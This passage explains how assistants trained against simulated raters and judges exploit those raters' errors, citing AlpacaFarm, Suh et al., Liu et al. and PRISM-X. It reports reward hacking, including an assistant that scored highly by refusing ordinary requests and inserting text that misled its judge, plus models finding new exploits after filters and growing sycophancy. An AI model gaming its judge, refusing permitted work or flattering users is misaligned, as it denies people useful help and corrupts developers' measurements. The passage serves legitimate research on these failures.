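More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. On a 100-point measure of how closely ratings matched human ones, Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, scored 78.3 and GPT-5.1 scored 72.1, while people scored 97.4 against each other. Across all the measures of behaviour and judgment, OpenAI's more capable GPT models resembled people more closely, but this pattern didn't hold reliably for other models. The models of late 2026 may therefore still not match human ratings closely.

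Simulated customers were also too cooperative, so the assistant completed more tasks with them than with people. Raters judge the conversation they had, so a simulator that has an easier conversation is rating something different from what a person would rate. PRISM-X found a related problem in ordinary chat, where GPT-4o predicted people's rankings less well after holding its own conversations than after reading the ones those people had.

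### How training exploits a simulator's errors

The hardest change for a simulated rater comes from training an assistant to score well with it. The assistant learns to produce more of whatever the simulator scores highly, including things it scores highly by mistake.

A simple model shows why ordinary accuracy can be misleading here:

simulator's score = real quality + error

Suppose that the quality of replies and the simulator's error in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. The simulator then picks the better of two random replies 75% of the time. If the developer generates 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 of these standard deviations above average. On average, only half of this comes from quality, so the simulator overrates the chosen reply by about 2.3 standard deviations, even though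 its average error over all 1,000 replies is zero.

The chosen reply is still much better than average in this example. The outcome is worse when an assistant can keep increasing a feature that people like only up to a point. Maria may have judged replies of 50 to 350 words and usually preferred the longer one. A simulator could learn from this that longer is better, and an assistant trained to score well with it could produce 2,000-word replies that Maria would hate. Her past judgments can't correct this error because she never saw a reply that long.

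*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training replies and its accuracy on the optimised assistant's replies. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the assistant's score keeps rising while its real quality falls.

### AlpacaFarm and the use of noise

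An early study, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), found that a simulated rater can agree well with people and still fail to reveal over-optimisation. It compared preference labels from crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters that used different models, prompts and examples. The researchers flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

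Researchers trained reward models on the raters' labels and then optimised assistants against these models more and more strongly. With human labels, people's preference for the assistants' replies rose at first and then fell. The varied, noisy pool of simulated raters reproduced this pattern when its members judged the replies. With the single GPT-4 rater, preference did not fall, although this rater agreed with people at least as well as the pool did.

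A developer relying on that one rater would have concluded that stronger optimisation was safe, and would also have chosen the wrong method. The GPT-4 rater strongly favoured generating 1,024 replies and keeping the one with the highest score, but people preferred an assistant trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In their judgments, the PPO assistant beat a reference model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for the other method.

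Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, which gives the assistant more errors to exploit. A simulator without this inconsistency makes the problem look easier than it is.

But noise is harmful when training a good assistant. The assistant trained on the noisy pool's labels beat the reference model in only 43% of comparisons judged by people, about the same as before training (44%). The one trained on the single GPT-4 rater's labels reached 50%. A developer might therefore use a noisy simulator to compare training methods and a consistent one to train the final assistant. These are old models answering simple, single-turn requests, so the exact amount of noise used here may not suit other settings.

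### Recent tests of training against simulators

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant in conversations with one of two simulated users, then checked the results with 283 people. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The simulated users wrote only the user's side of the conversation, and separate language-model judges scored the assistant.

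| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 with the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score out of 100 with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Human preference over the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's simulated score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. Testing with the other simulator showed a smaller gain of 12 points, but this still overstated the improvement. Both tests used the same judges, so any errors in their judgments would have affected both results.

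A larger fine-tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model didn't. This suggests that data from real people mattered more than the simulator's general ability, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar failure with a simulated user whose messages varied little. The agent trained with it earned higher rewards in training but did worse when other models played the user.

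A judge can also become unreliable when assistants are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained assistants against the small judges. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the assistants eventually got almost perfect scores from them, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using a bigger non-reasoning judge delayed this drop but didn't prevent it.

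High agreement with a larger model on a fixed set of replies didn't predict which judges would work for training assistants. Two reasoning judges of the same size agreed with the larger model almost equally, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859 for the one that had learned from the larger model's written reasoning and 0.851 for the one that hadn't. Only assistants trained against the first judge earned high scores from the larger model.

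When Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the best-scoring assistant got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge. It also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Checking one model's verdict with another is weak protection, because the same trick can mislead both. The study used no human ratings, but a person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would be very unlikely to be fooled.

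Blocking known ways to exploit a judge one at a time may not be enough. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small judge model learned to write overlong, repetitive and excessively polite replies. When the researchers added filters and a reward based on length, the models learned other exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to exploit as a judge, but the researchers didn't train models against it, so its weaknesses had less chance to emerge.

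A simulator that predicted ratings perfectly would still carry a risk, because people can give high ratings to behaviour that is bad for them. In PRISM-X, tuning on human ratings raised assistants' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.63 points. Participants gave higher ratings to both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Better predictions of short-term ratings wouldn't fix this, so developers would need to measure longer-term effects separately.

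The most direct safeguard against errors in the simulator is to collect new human judgments as the assistant changes. A developer could pause training at intervals, have people compare the latest replies, and check whether the simulator still predicts their choices. The new judgments could also help retrain it. Collecting them is demanding for a simulator of one person, since only Maria can supply the judgments that would show whether simulated Maria is still accurate.
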